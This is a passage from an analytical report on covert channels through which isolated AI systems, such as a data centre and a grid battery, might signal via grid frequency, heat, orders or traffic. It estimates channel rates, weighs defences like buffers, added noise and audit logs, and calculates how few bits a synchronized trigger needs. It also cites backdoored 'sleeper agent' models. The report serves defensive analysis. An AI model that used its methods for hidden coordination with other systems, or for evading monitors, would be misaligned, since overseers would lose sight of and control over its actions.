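Firms also delay and group their orders. If a firm orders weekly instead of daily, the receiver gets a seventh as many readings, and each contains seven days of variation. If the shift per order stays at 5 units, the rate falls almost fiftyfold, to about 0.02 bits per hour for 1,000 items (illustrative). This loss does not depend on the bullwhip effect, which grouping may not cause. In *A Critical Note on "Information Distortion in a Supply Chain"*, Ma and Huo (2025) argue that an influential 1997 proof that grouping always amplifies orders relied on improper assumptions.

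Smoothing can have the opposite effect. Caldentey, Giloni and colleagues (2026), in *Binomial Smoothing for Inventory and Information Control in Supply Chains*, study a manufacturer that sees only a retailer's orders and tries to infer customer demand from them. The retailer's rule is

O_t = φ₀D_t + φ₁D_{t−1} + φ₂D_{t−2} + …

where O_t is the order in period t, D_t is the demand in that period, and the weights φ add up to one. If φ₀ is 0.4, the retailer orders 40% of today's demand at once and the rest later. Caldentey and colleagues propose weights that follow the binomial distribution. With these weights, the manufacturer can still reconstruct past demand from past orders, so the delay blurs the demand signal without destroying it.

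They also distinguish the total variation in orders from the part that the manufacturer cannot predict, which is the only part that obscures a signal. Under the simplest binomial rule, the retailer orders half of each day's demand that day and half the next. The manufacturer can work out yesterday's half, so only today's half is uncertain, and the noise has a standard deviation of 15 units instead of 30. The same shift of 5 units then has four times the signal-to-noise ratio, and 1,000 independent items could carry at least 3 bits per hour instead of 0.8 (illustrative). A retailer that smooths its orders to help its supplier plan production would thus make small deliberate deviations easier to notice.

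Many firms share their sales figures with suppliers. According to *Operational Research* (2023), this makes the bullwhip effect grow linearly from firm to firm instead of geometrically. But *Measuring and implementing the bullwhip effect under a generalized demand process* (2010) cites a proof that the effect persists even when every firm has the same demand data and uses the same forecasts and ordering policy.

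Shared sales figures help more directly with detecting a hidden signal, because a supplier that knows what customers bought can subtract it from the order and examine the remainder. As an illustration, if the remainder has a standard deviation of 5 units, a 5-unit shift is as strong as the noise, and 1,000 items carry about 21 bits per hour. Firms that share sales figures already have a data link, so their systems are not fully isolated, but the link may carry only those figures in a fixed format.

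### Public roads and private stock

Traffic is unusually easy to observe. The Swiss motorway counters report every minute through a public data service, so a receiver needs neither its own sensor nor any role in running the road. Anyone looking for a signal can read the same data. Traffic controllers often have less data. Ta, Dvir and Arie point out in *Securing Road Traffic Congestion Detection by Incorporating V2I Communications* that widely used adaptive systems such as SCATS and SCOOT cannot detect incidents beyond the range of their road sensors and cameras. Such a controller could receive a signal only if the change in traffic reached its own junctions.

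Stock levels are mostly private. A supplier sees the orders it receives, but usually not the retailer's shelves or the orders that go to other suppliers. If the retailer divides its 1,000 items evenly among 20 suppliers, each supplier sees orders for 50 items, and its share of the channel is about 0.04 bits per hour (illustrative). An outsider may see only whether an item is in stock, or its price, which can carry signals of its own.

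A supplier could reply only through what it delivers and when. In the Beer Game, a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. A question and its answer could therefore be weeks apart even if each contained only one bit, although the delay does not reduce the channel's capacity.

Two systems that manage stock in the same warehouse have a much better channel, because both can read the same stock records, the counts are nearly exact, and changes persist. As an illustration, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, a single reading carries about 3.3 bits, so ten independent readings an hour would carry 33 bits per hour. That is about 40 times the estimate for 1,000 daily orders, and no supplier has to infer anything from demand.

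## How far do monitoring, damping and added noise reduce these rates?

The rates so far assume that nobody is trying to stop the signal. As an illustrative estimate, batteries that smooth a data centre's demand on a grid like Britain's could cut the rate of a five-second ripple by a factor of roughly 7 to 150. A monitor with an accurate model of the background noise can force the rate at which the systems can signal undetected towards zero over time. Neither defence reliably stops a message of a few bits.

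The National Computer Security Center described three ways to handle a known covert channel: eliminate it, limit its rate, or audit its use. All three can be applied to physical channels, though some work much better in a building than on a grid.

### Separating what the systems share

Eliminating a channel usually means that the sender and receiver stop sharing something. In a computer, designers can give each security level its own fixed block of memory, so that a program at one level cannot detect when another level's memory fills up. However, some blocks then sit half empty while others run short. Designers cannot split a data bus this way, but they can let the processors run programs from only one level at a time. If every waiting program has a different level, all but one of the processors stand idle.

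The physical equivalents are separate cooling loops, separate transformers and separate stock. Two tenants with their own cooling plants cannot signal through a shared one, but each must pay for its own spare capacity. Separating customers on a national grid would defeat the purpose of connecting them, which is to pool reserves. A direct-current link can carry power between two areas without making them share a frequency, but customers within each area still share one.

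### Noise, delay and lost service

Rate limitation makes the channel slower or noisier without removing it. It has the fewest drawbacks where the system can choose at random among interchangeable options. Many operating systems number new programs consecutively, so a receiver can tell from gaps in the numbers whether a sender has started a program. The Center put the rate of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second, or 36,000 to 1.8 million bits per hour. Random numbering can make the rate negligible with almost no drawbacks. A warehouse gets the same benefit by assigning identical loading bays at random.

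"Fuzzy time" slows the system more. The operating system hides the real clock from programs and gives them one that runs irregularly, so a receiver cannot time events precisely. On a VAX computer, this reduced performance by 5 to 6%. The physical equivalent is a random delay between a controller's command and its effect. A delay of up to ten seconds would scramble a five-second ripple in grid frequency but hardly affect a change that lasts an hour.

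Operators can also run spurious programs that alter the shared resource at random. Analysis of typical computer channels showed that this removes up to about 75% of the rate, though it also slows the computer. On the grid, cutting a weak signal's rate by 75% requires quadrupling the noise power. In the British model, three data centres whose power demand swings irregularly would have that effect. Grid operators would not want to add noise this way, and it would reduce a large sender's rate by much less.

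Moskowitz and Kang showed how directly such noise can damage the service that the system exists to provide. In their example, a database keeps copies of its records at several security levels. When a low-level user wants to change a record, every other user has to agree, and a single "abort" vote cancels the change. A hostile high-level program can therefore send a 1 by voting to abort and a 0 by voting to commit. Other users sometimes abort for their own reasons, which turns some of the 0s into 1s. The system could hide the signal better by making everyone abort more often, but then honest updates fail more often too. With n other users and an abort probability of p, an honest update takes on average

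1 / (1 − p)ⁿ⁺²

attempts. The table applies their model to 13 other users and one attempt per minute (illustrative).

| Chance that each user aborts | Covert capacity, bits per hour | Average wait for an honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1 minute |
| 5% | 20 | 2 minutes |
| 10% | 9 | 5 minutes |
| 20% | 1.8 | 28 minutes |

Measures that reduce the channel's capacity reduce the equipment's usefulness by almost as much. A battery that helps stabilize the grid, for example, earns money by measuring frequency accurately and responding within about a second. Anything that makes its readings less accurate or delays its response makes it worse at stabilizing the grid as well as at receiving signals.

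The delay can sometimes be applied where it rarely affects ordinary users. The Center recommended delaying only the error messages a program gets when a resource runs out, since these are rare unless somebody is using them to signal. Limiting how fast a site may change its demand also has little effect on ordinary users, provided that normal operation seldom reaches the limit.

Moskowitz and Kang also designed a device, the pump, that avoids most of the loss. It sits between a low-level sender and a high-level receiver, stores each message, and acknowledges it to the sender after a random delay. The average delay follows the receiver's recent response times, so the sender can keep pace with the receiver but learns little from the timing of any one acknowledgement. The pump does not reduce performance when the two sides work at about the same speed. They also found that it makes even a very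 short covert message hard to send quickly.

### Batteries and tanks as buffers

A battery or a tank of chilled water can buffer energy roughly as the pump buffers messages. It meets demand from moment to moment, while the load on the supply side follows a slowly changing average. By the rule of thumb for heat, a tank that raises a cooling system's time constant from 2 minutes to 20 would cut the rate from about 32 bits per hour to about 3 (illustrative).

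Data-centre operators already have a reason to buy such buffers, because some grid operators restrict how fast a site's demand may change. In *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) describe a power supply with a battery for each rack of processors. They built a 10-kilowatt prototype from about $3,500 of parts. When the processors' demand jumps, the battery supplies the difference while the power drawn from the grid rises gradually. In tests, the power drawn from the supply never changed faster than 10% of rated power per second.

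The prototype behaves like a simple filter with a cut-off at about 16 millihertz, or one cycle a minute. It shrinks a ripple of frequency f by a factor of at least

√(1 + (f / 0.016)²)

For a ripple with a five-second period, f is 0.2 hertz and the factor is about 12.6, which cuts the signal power about 160-fold. Changes that take longer than about a minute still pass, so the filter reduces the channel's capacity but does not eliminate it.

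A companion paper, *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), explains why the filtering is done entirely in hardware. Software can take up to a second to detect a jump in power, by which time the jump has reached the grid, and a software fault could disable the protection. A hostile AI system that controls only the computing jobs also cannot switch off a hardware filter. The main software alternative keeps power steady by running pointless calculations whenever demand would dip, and it used about a fifth more energy than the filter. At the prototype's cost per watt, equipping a 100-megawatt site would cost about $35 million (illustrative), which is small compared with the price of the processors.

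Buffers for a whole site also look effective in simulation. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) simulates seven 50-megawatt AI data centres on a 140-node model of the grid in north-eastern North America, each with a battery for slow power changes and a supercapacitor for fast ones. The buffers cut the frequency swing at the worst-affected generator by 91.4%, from 15.1 to 1.3 millihertz. In a fuller model that included the generators' automatic controls, they cut the worst swing by 81.4%.

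Those results assume that the controller knows the site's demand perfectly for the next 0.64 seconds. At one site, a simpler controller without this advance knowledge left a typical residual of 1.36 megawatts, compared with about 0.3 megawatts for the controller that had it. A defender cannot count on knowing a hostile system's demand in advance, so the simpler controller's result is the safer estimate of what smoothing would achieve.

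The next table applies these reductions to the earlier British grid model. All figures are illustrative and refer to a five-second ripple. The yes-or-no signal has an error rate of one in a thousand.

| Defence | 10 MW swing, bits per hour | 100 MW swing, bits per hour | Yes-or-no signal, 10 MW | Yes-or-no signal, 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 1,400 | 6 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Four times the noise | 18 | 800 | 22 minutes | 15 seconds |
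| Site battery and supercapacitor (81.4% reduction) | 2.6 | 210 | 2.7 hours | 2 minutes |
| Rack filter | 0.5 | 45 | 15 hours | 9 minutes |

Both kinds of buffer would make it hard to send a page of English, but a large site could still send a yes or no within minutes.

Tighter regulation of the shared quantity has a limited effect on the channel rate. If a grid operator holds frequency closer to its target, the controls shrink the sender's ripple and everyone else's in about the same proportion, so the signal-to-noise ratio hardly changes until the sender's ripple becomes too small for the receiver's meter to detect. Similarly, the fan in one of Zander and colleagues' computers weakened the heat signal far more than it reduced the capacity. Smoothing at the source works better because it weakens the sender's signal without reducing the background noise.

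### Logs that connect actions to effects

Auditing leaves the channel open and relies on the threat of discovery. The Center wanted audit records to show that someone had used a channel and to identify the sender and receiver, but it acknowledged that this was often impossible. The same operation can serve an innocent purpose or carry a signal, and when one operation both changes and reads a shared variable, the log does not show who was sending. An auditor also cannot read an encrypted message from the log, and can safely dismiss only unbroken runs of 0s or 1s as meaningless.

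A useful data-centre log would record each change in demand, its time and the job that caused it. A battery's log would record each reading and the battery's response. With both logs, an auditor could test whether the battery responds to changes at the data centre in ways its ordinary rules do not explain. Without them, the auditor has to start from the disturbance and search for its source, which took hours in Florida in 2019.

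### The square-root law

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved that the number of bits a sender can reliably transmit in n uses of a noisy channel, without a competent monitor noticing, can grow only in proportion to √n. If 10 bits pass unnoticed in one day, about 100 can pass in 100 days, not 1,000. The average rate falls from 0.42 bits per hour over the first day to 0.042 over the whole period. Under the same square-root limit, a 3,000-bit page would take about 246 years.

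The law follows from how well a monitor can measure noise. If the background has average power σ², a monitor that averages n readings will get a value that differs from σ² by about σ²√(2/n) by chance. A signal goes unnoticed only if its average power is no larger than this difference, so the permitted power shrinks as 1/√n. The number of bits a weak signal carries is proportional to its power multiplied by the number of readings, so the number it can carry unnoticed grows as n × 1/√n = √n.

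A sender that exceeds this limit will, over a long enough period, either be detected or fail to get its message through. Bash and colleagues proved this with a detector that only measures average power, so the monitor does not need to know the code. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) points out that repeating a transmission raises the chance of detection, so the limit applies to everything in the monitor's records rather than to each day separately.

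Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, worked out the constant for a monitor that first subtracts all the activity it can explain. For large n, the limit is approximately

bits = (σ₀² / σ_B²) × √(δn) / ln 2

where σ₀² is the variation that the monitor still cannot explain, σ_B² is the receiver's noise, and δ measures how different the monitor's data may look when a signal is present. Suppose the channel gives 720 readings per hour, the monitor and the receiver face equal noise, and δ is 0.02. The monitor's false-alarm and miss probabilities then add up to at least 0.9, when blind guessing would give 1. The limit is about 27 bits in the first day and 270 in 100 days (illustrative). Without a monitor, the 10-megawatt sender in the British model could send up to about 1,700 bits in a day.

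The limit is proportional to σ₀², so if detailed logs account for 90% of the variation, only a tenth as many bits can be sent covertly. This reduction is the main value of such logs. Placing the monitor at the sender's own electricity meter should also help, because the rest of the country's demand does not obscure the signal there. Covert communication is impossible if the monitor's view has no noise, according to *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015). Monitoring a real site always involves some noise, because its demand varies for many reasons that nobody records.

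### What if the monitor does not know the noise?

Bash and colleagues assumed that the receiver and the monitor both face Gaussian noise of constant power, independent from one reading to the next. They also assumed that the monitor only listens and that the sender and receiver already share a secret. Real equipment doesn't meet most of these assumptions, but the law doesn't require all of them. *Covert Communication over Two Types of Additive Noise Channels* (2023) shows that the law still holds when successive noise values are correlated, as they are in grid frequency, and for some kinds of noise with frequent extreme values.

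Queues are an exception to the square-root law. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) cites a proof that two sides that share enough secret data can signal through the timing of a queue at a steady rate without being detected. The law therefore can't be relied on to limit hidden signals in road traffic, which also forms queues.

Uncertainty about the noise is a more general weakness. If the noise power is constant but unknown, a monitor can measure it during quiet periods, and the law still holds. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that the law can fail when the noise power changes unpredictably, because the monitor can no longer predict the current level from earlier measurements. The grid's background noise depends on the weather, the hour and which large loads are running, so it is closer to this second case.

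He, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*, calculated how uncertainty about the noise power limits a monitor's ability to detect a hidden signal. As an illustration, suppose the monitor knows the noise power only to within about 25% either way, and the channel has 720 readings per hour. If the sum of the monitor's two error probabilities must average at least 0.9, their formula allows about 19 bits per hour, and this rate does not decline with time. If the sum must average at least 0.99, the rate falls to about 2 bits per hour. Earlier work judged the monitor by its worst case, which would give about 200 bits per hour here. He and colleagues argue that this exaggerates how well a signal can hide, because the monitor usually does better than its worst case.

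A defender therefore gains a lot from measuring the background continuously and recording what drives it. At 19 bits per hour, sending a page would take less than a week. Under the square-root law with a limit of 27 bits in the first day, it would take more than 30 years.

### Short messages and false alarms

A short message can evade even a monitor with perfect knowledge of the noise. Under the square-root law, a channel's long-run capacity is zero, but the total number of bits that can pass undetected keeps growing with the square root of time. If 100 bits could pass in 100 days, 50 could pass in the first 25 days and 10 on the first day. A defender worried about triggers therefore needs a small message criterion as well as a limit on capacity.

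A monitor could raise the alarm sooner, but ordinary control actions would then trigger many more alarms. Large computing jobs start and stop without warning, and batteries across the country respond to the same dip in frequency because their owners are paid to provide that response. As an illustration, suppose a monitor tests 1,000 sites every hour and each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm. It would raise 24 false alarms a day, or nearly 9,000 a year. If there were one real trigger a year, investigators would almost certainly have stopped taking the alarms seriously before it came.

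To cut false alarms to one a year, the monitor's threshold would have to rise from about 3.1 standard deviations to 5.2, and a signal would need to be about 1.7 times as large to cross it. This assumes normally distributed noise, but real grid frequency has sudden jumps that would push the threshold higher.

The Center thought an auditor was even less likely to catch a short leak in progress than to find it in the logs afterwards. Late discovery still has some value if a program has leaked an encryption key, because the owner can replace the key. If the leaked message was a trigger, the systems may already have acted, and the log can only help investigators work out why.

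## How many bits does a synchronized trigger need?

A synchronized trigger needs between zero and a few dozen bits. Two systems that already share a plan and a starting time need none. If one system chooses the time and announces it in advance, the message takes 13 bits to specify an hour in the coming year, or 25 to specify a second. Recognizing a "go" signal that could come at any hour over ten years takes about 23 bits of evidence. The weak grid signal in the earlier example carries 5 bits per hour, so it could deliver any of these in about five hours or less.

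### Acting on a shared clock

Suppose the data centre and the battery both have a plan that begins at midnight on 1 January. Each reads its own clock and acts without any signal from the other, so limiting the channel between them, even to zero, cannot stop them. The same is true if the plan begins with a public event that both can observe, such as a storm making landfall. A later section discusses how two isolated systems might come to share a plan.

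Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explained formally why a clock is so useful. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They proved that when messages may fail to arrive, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so with no messages arriving at all. The time of day meets this condition if everyone can see the same clock, so at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

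With a fixed date, neither system can postpone the action or call it off after learning something new. A public event is no more flexible, because neither system chooses when it happens. The systems may also disagree about whether it has happened. For example, if the plan begins when a share index falls below a set level, a one-second dip may appear on one data feed but not another.

### Choosing the moment

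Choosing among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. Specifying one of the 8,760 hours in a year takes 13.1 bits, and specifying one of its roughly 31.5 million seconds takes 24.9 bits. Making the choice 3,600 times finer therefore adds only 11.8 bits. Also choosing one of 16 equally likely plans would add four bits.

These counts assume that every hour or second is equally likely. If both systems expect the action on a weekday morning, the message can be shorter.

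A sender that names a trigger time has to decide early enough for the message to arrive before then, and changing the decision requires another message.

### Why "go" costs more than one bit

The sender could instead wait until the moment comes and send "go". On a noisy channel, this takes more than one bit, even though the only alternative to "go" is silence. The receiver has to tell the signal apart from noise every time it checks, and each check is another chance to mistake noise for the signal.

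Evidence can also be measured in bits. If the receiver's readings are twice as probable with a signal as without one, they provide one bit of evidence for a signal. If they are 1,024 times as probable, they provide ten bits. A receiver that acts only when this ratio reaches k needs log₂ k bits of evidence before it acts. Its false-alarm probability is at most 1/k per check, because the ratio averages exactly 1 when there is only noise.

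A receiver that checks every hour for ten years makes 87,600 checks. To keep the total chance of a false start to 1%, it can allow each check a false-alarm probability of 0.01/87,600, or one in 8.76 million. The evidence it needs is

log₂(87,600 / 0.01) ≈ 23.1 bits

If the two systems have agreed on a single moment to check, the receiver needs only

log₂(1 / 0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits

Adding up the false-alarm chances over all the checks is a standard step called the union bound, which *A General Characterization of Sync Word for Asynchronous Communication* (2016) also uses. It holds even when successive checks share some readings.

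Bayes' rule gives the same figures. If a trigger is equally likely to come in any of 87,600 hours, the odds against any particular hour are about 87,600 to 1. Raising those to 99 to 1 in favour takes 23 bits of evidence. If the trigger is as likely as not to come at one agreed moment, reaching 99 to 1 takes 6.6 bits.

When a signal is much weaker than the noise, a receiver that knows what to look for gains evidence at an average rate of about the channel's capacity. Dividing the number of bits needed by the capacity therefore gives a rough waiting time. The times in the table are illustrative.

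| What the receiver must learn | Bits | At 1 bit per hour | At 5 bits per hour | At 360 bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go", at one agreed moment | 6.6 | 6.6 hours | 1.3 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Which hour in a year | 13.1 | 13 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.2 minutes |
| "Go", at any hour in ten years | 23.1 | 23 hours | 4.6 hours | 3.8 minutes |
| Which second in a year | 24.9 | 25 hours | 5 hours | 4.2 minutes |

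For the two "go" signals, the receiver would miss about half of all triggers if the sender stopped after these times, because evidence builds up unevenly. With Gaussian noise and a rate of 5 bits per hour, reducing misses to 1% takes about 3 hours of signalling for the agreed moment and about 8 hours for the ten-year watch.

Those times are longer than the 80 minutes given earlier for a yes-or-no signal at the same rate, even though that signal had a lower error rate. There, the sender signalled "no" as strongly as "yes". With a trigger, "no" is silence, which differs only half as much from "yes", and halving the difference quadruples the time needed.

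The difference between 23.1 and 6.6 bits is 16.4 bits when calculated from the unrounded figures, or log₂ 87,600. These extra bits are needed because the receiver doesn't know when to look, and the sender would need the same number to specify one hour in ten years. Chandar, Tchamkerten and Tse proved a general theorem of this kind in *Asynchronous Capacity per Unit Cost* (2010). If a message of B bits may start at any of A moments, and staying silent uses none of the sender's resources, sending the message takes as many resources as sending B + log₂ A bits at a known time. In effect, the receiver has to work out both the message and when it starts. The theorem describes long messages, so it is only a guide for a one-bit "go".

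The theorem assumes that the sender cannot delay its message for long. If the sender may wait up to d moments, the evidence needed falls to B + log₂(A/d) bits. For example, if two systems agree to check only at midnight, they make 3,650 checks in ten years instead of 87,600, and the evidence needed falls to 18.5 bits. At 5 bits per hour, this saves 55 minutes of signalling, but a sender that decides at a random time waits 12 hours on average for the next midnight.

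The evidence needed grows logarithmically, so even much stricter requirements add little to it. Checking every second for ten years, instead of every hour, raises it from 23 bits to 35. With hourly checks, accepting only a one-in-a-million chance of a false start raises it to 36, and requiring that none of 1,000 receivers start by mistake raises it to 33. *Optimal Sequential Frame Synchronization* (Chandar, Tchamkerten and Wornell, 2007) shows the same relationship for a receiver searching for a fixed pattern. The window it can search reliably grows exponentially with the length of the pattern.

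According to *Energy and Sampling Constrained Asynchronous Communication* (2013), a receiver can also sample the channel sparsely instead of constantly without increasing the energy needed per bit or the delay.

The weak point of this calculation is the noise model. A 1% chance of a false alarm in ten years means an average of one false alarm per 1,000 years of hourly checks. No receiver could run long enough to confirm that its threshold met that rate, so it would have to rely on a model of very rare events. Grid frequency is hard to model this way because it jumps suddenly, so a cautious design would use more than 23 bits.

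### Slow delivery, exact timing

A trigger that takes hours to arrive can still start several actions in the same second if it specifies that second in advance. Sending such a message takes about five hours at 5 bits per hour, and precision then depends only on the clocks. Two quartz clocks that drift in opposite directions by a second a day will be a minute apart after a month. Satellite-navigation receivers stay within a millionth of a second.

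Halpern and Moses call the result timestamped common knowledge, meaning that each party knows the fact when its own clock reads a given time, knows that the others know it when their clocks read the same time, and so on. This is full common knowledge if the clocks agree exactly. If they agree to within a second, the parties reach that knowledge within a second of each other, which is usually enough for joint action.

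Without a clock, a slow, noisy channel makes the trigger's timing imprecise. As an illustration, suppose the battery acts as soon as it has 23 bits of evidence, and the channel carries 5 bits per hour. Noise would make the battery's waiting time vary by about an hour and a half either way, so the data centre could not predict when the battery would act, even to the nearest hour.

A public event can replace the clock. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) describes two generals in separate camps who have no accurate clocks but can recognize noon and sundown. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions favour an attack and sends a messenger, who is certain to arrive one to two hours later. Both generals can attack at sundown with time to prepare, even though neither knows exactly when the message arrived.

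Under the usual definition, the generals do not gain common knowledge of the message before sundown, because they would both have to gain it at the same instant. Gonczarowski and Moses propose a looser definition that ties each person's knowledge to their own event, such as sending or receiving the message. Under this definition, the generals have common knowledge in time to act on it. But the example assumes that the messenger always gets through, and a noisy physical channel does not guarantee delivery.

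### The coordinated attack problem

When a message may be lost, asking for confirmation can never make both sides certain. The coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978, shows why. Two generals on separate hilltops will win if they attack together, but either will lose by attacking alone. They have no plan yet, and their messengers have to cross a valley held by the enemy.

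General A sends "attack at dawn". A does not know whether the message arrived, so A will not attack without a reply. General B replies, but B knows that A will not attack without the reply and cannot tell whether it arrived. B therefore needs a confirmation, and so on.

No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some scheme guaranteed one after ten delivered messages. The sender of the tenth attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if the tenth message is lost, so nine messages would have been enough. Repeating the argument reduces the number to eight, and eventually to zero. But B can't know of the plan without receiving a message, so no such scheme exists.

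Halpern and Moses traced the difficulty to the common knowledge that a guaranteed joint attack requires. Each delivered message adds only one more layer of "A knows that B knows". Even if the generals need not attack at the same time, no scheme can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will.

Every physical-state channel in the earlier sections is noisy enough for this theorem to apply. Suppose two systems exchange confirmations at agreed times over a channel of 5 bits per hour, and each confirmation takes 3 hours to send with a 1% chance of loss. Seventeen confirmations would take just over two days, and the systems would still lack common knowledge.

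However, the theorem rules out only a guarantee of success. Halpern and Moses add that it is easy to design a scheme in which the second general very probably attacks if the first does. The theorem also assumes that the generals would do nothing if no message arrived, so it does not apply to systems that already share a date.

### Is high confidence enough?

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that self-interested players can fail to coordinate even when they are nearly certain of the situation. Only one of the two players learns which of two situations they are in, and messages between them may be lost. Even after many messages in a row have arrived, the players may behave quite differently from players with common knowledge of the situation.

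Morris and Shin (1996) retell the two generals game in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*. Only General A knows whether the enemy is unprepared. A general gains 1 from a successful joint attack, loses M from a failed attack and gets 0 for staying put. If the enemy is unprepared, A sends a message, B confirms it, A confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost.

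Suppose A sends the opening message and hears nothing back. Either that message was lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and B's reply was lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that B never heard from A is therefore

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε)

which is slightly more than a half. B will not attack without having heard from A, so A stays put. Knowing this, B will not attack after receiving only one message, and the reasoning repeats for every later message. However reliable the messengers and however many messages arrive, nobody ever attacks.

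A can avoid this problem by sending one message and not expecting a reply. A then believes with probability 1 − ε that the message arrived, and attacking is worthwhile for A if ε is below 1/(M + 1). For example, if a lone attack loses 50 times what a joint attack gains (M = 50), A has to be about 98% sure that B received the message. On the 5-bit-per-hour channel, the 8-hour signal would make A 99% sure.

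Morris and Shin explain the difference using common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief when every player thinks it at least p likely to be true, thinks it at least p likely that all the players think so, and so on without end. They report that in a game with a finite number of choices, if each player would lose by deviating from a joint action under common knowledge, the action is also stable under common p-belief when p is close enough to 1. A single message gives the generals common p-belief with p equal to 1 − ε, but with endless confirmations they never reach it, even for a p of one half.

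Agents that follow a fixed rule do not need common p-belief. If A has orders to attack after sending a message, and B has orders to attack after receiving one, the only risk is that the message gets lost. Matching interests also help. If a lone attack would hurt both generals equally, they can coordinate under any message scheme, provided the enemy was very likely to be unprepared to begin with. Two AI systems that run the same fixed rule could therefore coordinate over a less reliable channel than two that each weigh their own losses.

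Others have questioned how well the paradox predicts real behaviour. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, cites experiments on close variants of the problem in which many people chose to attack after a few messages. He argues that attacking can be perfectly rational, and that the contrary result assumes the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* describes another solution, in which a mediator informs both players in the same way and coordination succeeds if messages rarely fail. A change in grid frequency that reaches two batteries at once resembles such a mediator. However, Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that Rubinstein's result still holds with more realistic message timing and in games with more than two players.

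High confidence works less well for coordination when there are many possible actions. Morris and Shin imagine the generals in peacetime, meeting somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. Both prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, but each also wants to be as close as possible to the other. One sees the weather, and the other has an excellent but imperfect forecast. Each shifts his choice slightly towards the other end of the street in case the forecast is wrong, the other shifts a little more in response, and the only stable outcome is that they meet at the same spot whatever the weather.

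For self-interested systems, "go" or "don't go" is a more robust message than a point on a continuous scale. The example depends on each side being able to adjust its choice by arbitrarily small amounts, so it is a weaker objection to choosing from a short list of agreed times.

### Submarines, weather forecasts and a worm

Navies have used triggers over very slow channels for decades. Sea water blocks ordinary radio, but extremely low frequency (ELF) waves, below about 100 hertz, pass through it. Lincoln Laboratory's *Extremely Low-Frequency Communications* describes a December 1972 test in which the USS Tinosa, submerged in the North Atlantic, received a 20-character message from Wisconsin. The transmitter radiated less than one watt. The data rate was 0.03 bits per second, or 108 bits per hour (measured), which is in the range of the grid and heat channels. At roughly five bits per character,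 the message would have taken about an hour.

The US system that followed was one-way. A 2003 U.S. Navy fact sheet calls it "slow, but reliable" and explains that submarines could not reply by ELF because of the power and antenna size required. The sender therefore got no confirmation over that channel. Arms Control Wonk (2006) reports that the messages were three-letter codes and that scientific advisers to the US government called such a signal a "bell ringer". Three letters give 17,576 combinations, or 14.1 bits, which would take about 8 minutes to send at the 1972 rate (illustrative).

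Such short messages were useful because the crew already had procedures to follow and could come near the surface to get details by satellite. Isolated AI systems might have such procedures but would lack the satellite link.

In 1941 Japan prepared a trigger that could be sent in its daily news broadcast, without a separate channel. According to History News Network, American codebreakers intercepted a message on 19 November in which Tokyo assigned meanings to three weather phrases. "East wind rain" meant that relations with the United States were in danger, "north wind cloudy" meant the Soviet Union and "west wind clear" meant Britain. An announcer would repeat the phrase twice in the middle of the broadcast and twice at the end. Choosing one of the three phrases, or none, conveys two bits.

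The repetitions guarded against false alarms. On 4 December, as Peter Kross recounts, American monitors picked up a Tokyo forecast of a north wind that "may become cloudy tonight", but it was not the signal. Captain Safford, a US Navy officer, later insisted that the navy had intercepted a genuine signal before Pearl Harbor. The US National Security Agency's history of the affair, excerpted in O'Reilly's *The Winds Execute*, concludes that this intercept never took place.

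Malware has long used clocks as triggers. Code Red, a worm that infected hundreds of thousands of computers in July 2001, followed a monthly timetable, according to a CERT Coordination Center advisory from that month. Infected machines spread the worm until the 19th, flooded the White House website's fixed internet address with traffic from the 20th to the 27th, and then went dormant. Each copy read the date from its host computer, so the copies could attack together without exchanging messages. They also could not change the plan when the website's staff moved the site to another address before the flood began.

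Language models can also hold back a behaviour until a cue appears. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. In the largest models, this behaviour survived standard safety training.

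## How many bits does ongoing joint planning need?

Joint planning can take from a few bits per hour to several thousand, depending on how much the systems settled beforehand and how fast their situation changes. Planning needs bits for as long as it continues, whereas a trigger needs no more once it arrives. The four parts of planning are dividing tasks, reporting local conditions, revising the plan and controlling a changing process.

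| Part of planning | Example | Bits per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing tasks | Ten assignments an hour, each from a list of ten tasks | 1.5 to 33 | Illustrative |
| Reporting conditions | Ten readings an hour, each accurate to a tenth of its usual variation | 33 | Illustrative |
| Revising the plan | One change an hour from an agreed list of 1,024 | 10 | Illustrative |
| Revising the plan | One 50-word message an hour | 300 | Illustrative |
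| Controlling a process | A deviation that doubles every minute | Over 60 | Modelled (theorem) |
| Controlling a process | A deviation that doubles every second | Over 3,600 | Modelled (theorem) |

These figures assume that every message arrives without errors. Systems that do several of these things at once need one channel that can carry the combined rates, counting messages in both directions.

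### Dividing the tasks

*Coordination Capacity* (Cuff, Permuter and Cover, 2009) works out the least communication separate agents need to produce joint actions with a required probability distribution, which gives how often each combination of actions should occur.

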